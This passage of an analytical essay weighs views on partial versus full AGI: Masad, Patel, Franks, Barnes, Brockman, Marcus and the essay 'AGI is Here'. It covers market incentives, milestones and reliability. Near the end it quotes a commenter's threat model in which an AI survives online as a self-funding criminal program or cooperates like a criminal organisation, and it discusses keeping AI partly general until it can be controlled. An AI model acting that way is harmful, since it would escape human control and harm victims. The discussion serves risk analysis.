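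The incentive is plausible, but a smaller share of the effort can still be a larger amount. Suppose a company spends 100 on research, including 30 on new ways for machines to learn. Functional AGI then makes coding so profitable that the company doubles its research budget to 200. Even if it cuts the share for new learning methods to 20%, it now spends 40 on them. Masad's worry comes true if the share falls faster than the budget grows, or if the few researchers who could invent such methods all move to products. The agents could also do some of this research themselves, though there is little evidence that their help would broaden AI's abilities.

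Companies' current spending gives his worry some support. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), by Dwarkesh Patel, describes a supply chain of firms that build practice environments where AI models learn to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this preparation is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't.

A company that expects models to learn on the job in three years still has reason to train them on specific software now, because a model that uses Excel today can make a lot of money. Practising on many programs might also help a model learn the next one. Still, people don't need to rehearse every program they may ever use, and the money going into environments where models practise using software suggests that AI companies are preparing to sell partial generality for some time.

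### Good enough for the market

In a March 2025 Kennesaw State University article on "good enough" intelligence, Franks thinks that waiting for AGI is a mistake because society could experience almost all of its good and bad effects before AGI arrives. People feel safe because AGI looks far away, but a system that is good enough for many tasks may be only "quarters to years away". He wants governments and companies to prepare for such a system now, though he doesn't recommend building one.

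"Almost all" is too strong for effects that depend on the last few abilities, such as a hundredfold rise in a laboratory's output. Franks is more convincing about jobs that consist mostly of tasks AI already does well. An employer there can use a system with gaps, as long as it makes paying a person for slightly better work uneconomic. Franks listed OpenAI's o1 among the latest models when he wrote, so the date he gave for many tasks has already passed. The record since then is mixed. In programming, for example, agents have taken over much of the coding but not the rest of the job.

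Barnes argues that AGI might change humanity profoundly but that the market for it remains surprisingly small. He expects most of the profit to go to models that are "good enough" at general reasoning and exceptional at something specialised. He also expects software that picks the best model for a job and applies it to become the most important part of the industry. Barnes invests in young companies, few of which could afford to train a leading general model but many of which could build that kind of software.

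The best argument against him comes from Brockman, who says that separate models compete for the same limited computing power, while each improvement to a shared model helps every product built on it. The breadth of GPT-6 Astra favours Brockman so far. But both men could be right if general models do the reasoning and other firms add the data, tools and checks that a hospital or a law office needs. How much those firms can charge then depends on how much they have to add, which Brockman says is very little.

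### Whether any threshold is a milestone

Another school of thought rejects the assumption, shared by all the views so far, that reaching some level of ability would be an event. When the Manhattan Project tested a nuclear weapon, the explosion left no doubt that it had succeeded, and the consequences came within weeks. By contrast, no particular score separates a new AI model from the one before, and the model changes hospitals and factories only after people have built products around it, retrained staff and rewritten rules. Electricity and computers took decades to spread in this way. If AI does too, a company's announcement of AGI, partial or full, gives businesses and governments nothing to act on, and people will be able to say when AGI arrived only in retrospect.

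This view implies that whether AI is partially or fully general matters less than putting it to use. It explains why scores on realistic benchmarks can rise dramatically while the economy hardly changes. It also shows a weakness in definitions based on test performance.

Thresholds based on output are less exposed to this problem. Cotra's parity depends on what a sector would produce, so an excellent model that nobody has adopted doesn't count. AI research is also a special case because the companies that build the models are the first to use them, so AI can change the pace of their work without an industry having to reorganise first. METR found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled by October 2026.

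Sarma and colleagues suggest a more modest use for thresholds, as signals to reconsider a plan. Planners who had assumed slow progress would need to think again if AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automated more than half of AI research. Neither has clearly happened. The Bun port was a large project, but Sumner supervised it closely, and Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research work in August. Both thresholds are close enough that a planner would want to decide in advance what to do when AI reaches them.

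### The objection from reliability

Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who had disputed the claims about Astra, thinks the term AGI overstates what the technology can do. In a lecture at the Royal Society in October 2025, he called large language models "deeply flawed imitators" that benefit from the Eliza effect, people's tendency to credit a program with a mind because it talks like a person. R&D World quotes his examples, which include image models that draw five hands when asked for three and wiring diagrams that might kill someone who followed them. He attributes these failures to such systems' trouble with things unlike those they were trained on, a weakness he described in 1998.

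Marcus also claimed that progress from scaling, or adding data and computing power, was already fading. He compared scaling laws to Moore's law, an observed trend in computer chips that eventually ended, and cited the disappointing reception of GPT-5. That claim has held up poorly, because scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose steeply within a year of the lecture. Developers did more than add data and computing power, so the gain doesn't vindicate scaling alone, but it is hard to reconcile with a technology that had no room left to improve.

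The complaint about reliability has held up much better, since the 80% horizon at OpenAI has barely risen. A system can make original discoveries and still be a poor choice for drawing a wiring diagram unsupervised. Whether this makes "AGI" misleading depends on the listener. An engineer may take the term to mean broad competence, while a hospital manager may reasonably expect a machine she can trust like a competent colleague.

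*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* makes the stronger claim that language models have made no progress on any of six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. That is extreme, given that game-playing agents have since learned usable skills from video and that results on unfamiliar games are evidence of some generalisation. The essay is more convincing on continual learning, where the best current methods mostly amount to keeping notes.

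Marcus's view of what to aim for is closer to Barnes's than to that of most critics of AI. He says that AGI "might not even be the right goal, at least right now", and his favourite system is AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind program that only predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. He believes the mind has different parts that work in different ways, and would build AI from different parts too. Goldfeder and colleagues also reject AGI as a goal, but their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, has to learn new skills quickly, which AlphaFold can't do.

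AlphaFold shows how much a specialised tool can achieve, but researchers still have to choose which protein to study and notice when a result contradicts an earlier experiment. A partly general agent that can run AlphaFold could take over some of this work. Developers can build such agents while continuing to work on specialised tools, and the agents become more useful as the tools improve.

### Machines that already qualify

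The online essay *AGI is Here* argued in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 were a "minimum viable AGI". Its author said that in 2018 he would have expected AGI to think, plan, achieve goals, and be flexible enough to "meaningfully attempt" most human tasks. He accepted that the models lacked continual learning and robot bodies, but thought they were general enough to start using the name. One commenter insisted that AGI allows no exceptions.

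This criterion only requires a system to attempt the work. Agents that attempted open-ended AI research would therefore meet it for that field, even though reviewers firmly rejected the two papers they produced. A criterion based on success would give a different answer for each field. One commenter made nearly this point, saying that the author had mostly seen the models at coding, which their developers had designed them for, and that their competence dropped steeply elsewhere. Another compared the arrival of AGI to hikers walking up a mountain into cloud, where nobody can say at which step they entered it but they should rope themselves together at some point.

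The author more or less agreed. He said that he wasn't trying to give a rigorous definition, that he was frightened, and that he hoped the declaration would persuade people to support a pause in development. Huang made a similar declaration to investors for the opposite reason. People can use the same claim to slow the industry down or to sell it more chips, so readers can infer little from the claim alone about what its author thinks people should do.

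Masad, Marcus and *AGI is Here* all describe a system that is very capable on familiar kinds of problem, less dependable on unfamiliar ones, and unable to learn a job as an employee does. Masad calls it functional AGI, Marcus calls it a flawed imitator, and *AGI is Here* calls it minimum viable AGI. Brockman's prediction differs because his floor would remove most of the gaps. Partial generality is the safer forecast for the next few years because it needs no new discovery, whereas a floor probably requires a method of lasting learning that nobody has yet demonstrated. One commenter on the essay thought such a method might take six months or six years.

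The same commenter gave a reason to welcome the delay. He named four AI abilities that would worry him: surviving online as a self-funding criminal program, replacing a junior office worker, replacing a junior AI researcher, and cooperating in groups as dangerous as a criminal organisation. He argued that all four require long-range planning and continual learning, so the lack of these two skills limits what an AI can do without human help. If he is right, it makes sense to stop deliberately at partial generality, at least until people know how to control a more general AI.

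The protection is incomplete, however. Scammers already use AI to clone voices and write convincing messages, and they do the planning themselves. Another commenter thought that notes, stored skills and groups of agents that check one another might already provide a crude substitute for continual learning. Outside developers can add all of these through a model's harness, so the company that trained the model can't guarantee that it will stay limited in this way. A company that chose to leave out continual learning would also give up one of the main things employers value in a new employee, and any rival that solved the problem could offer it instead.
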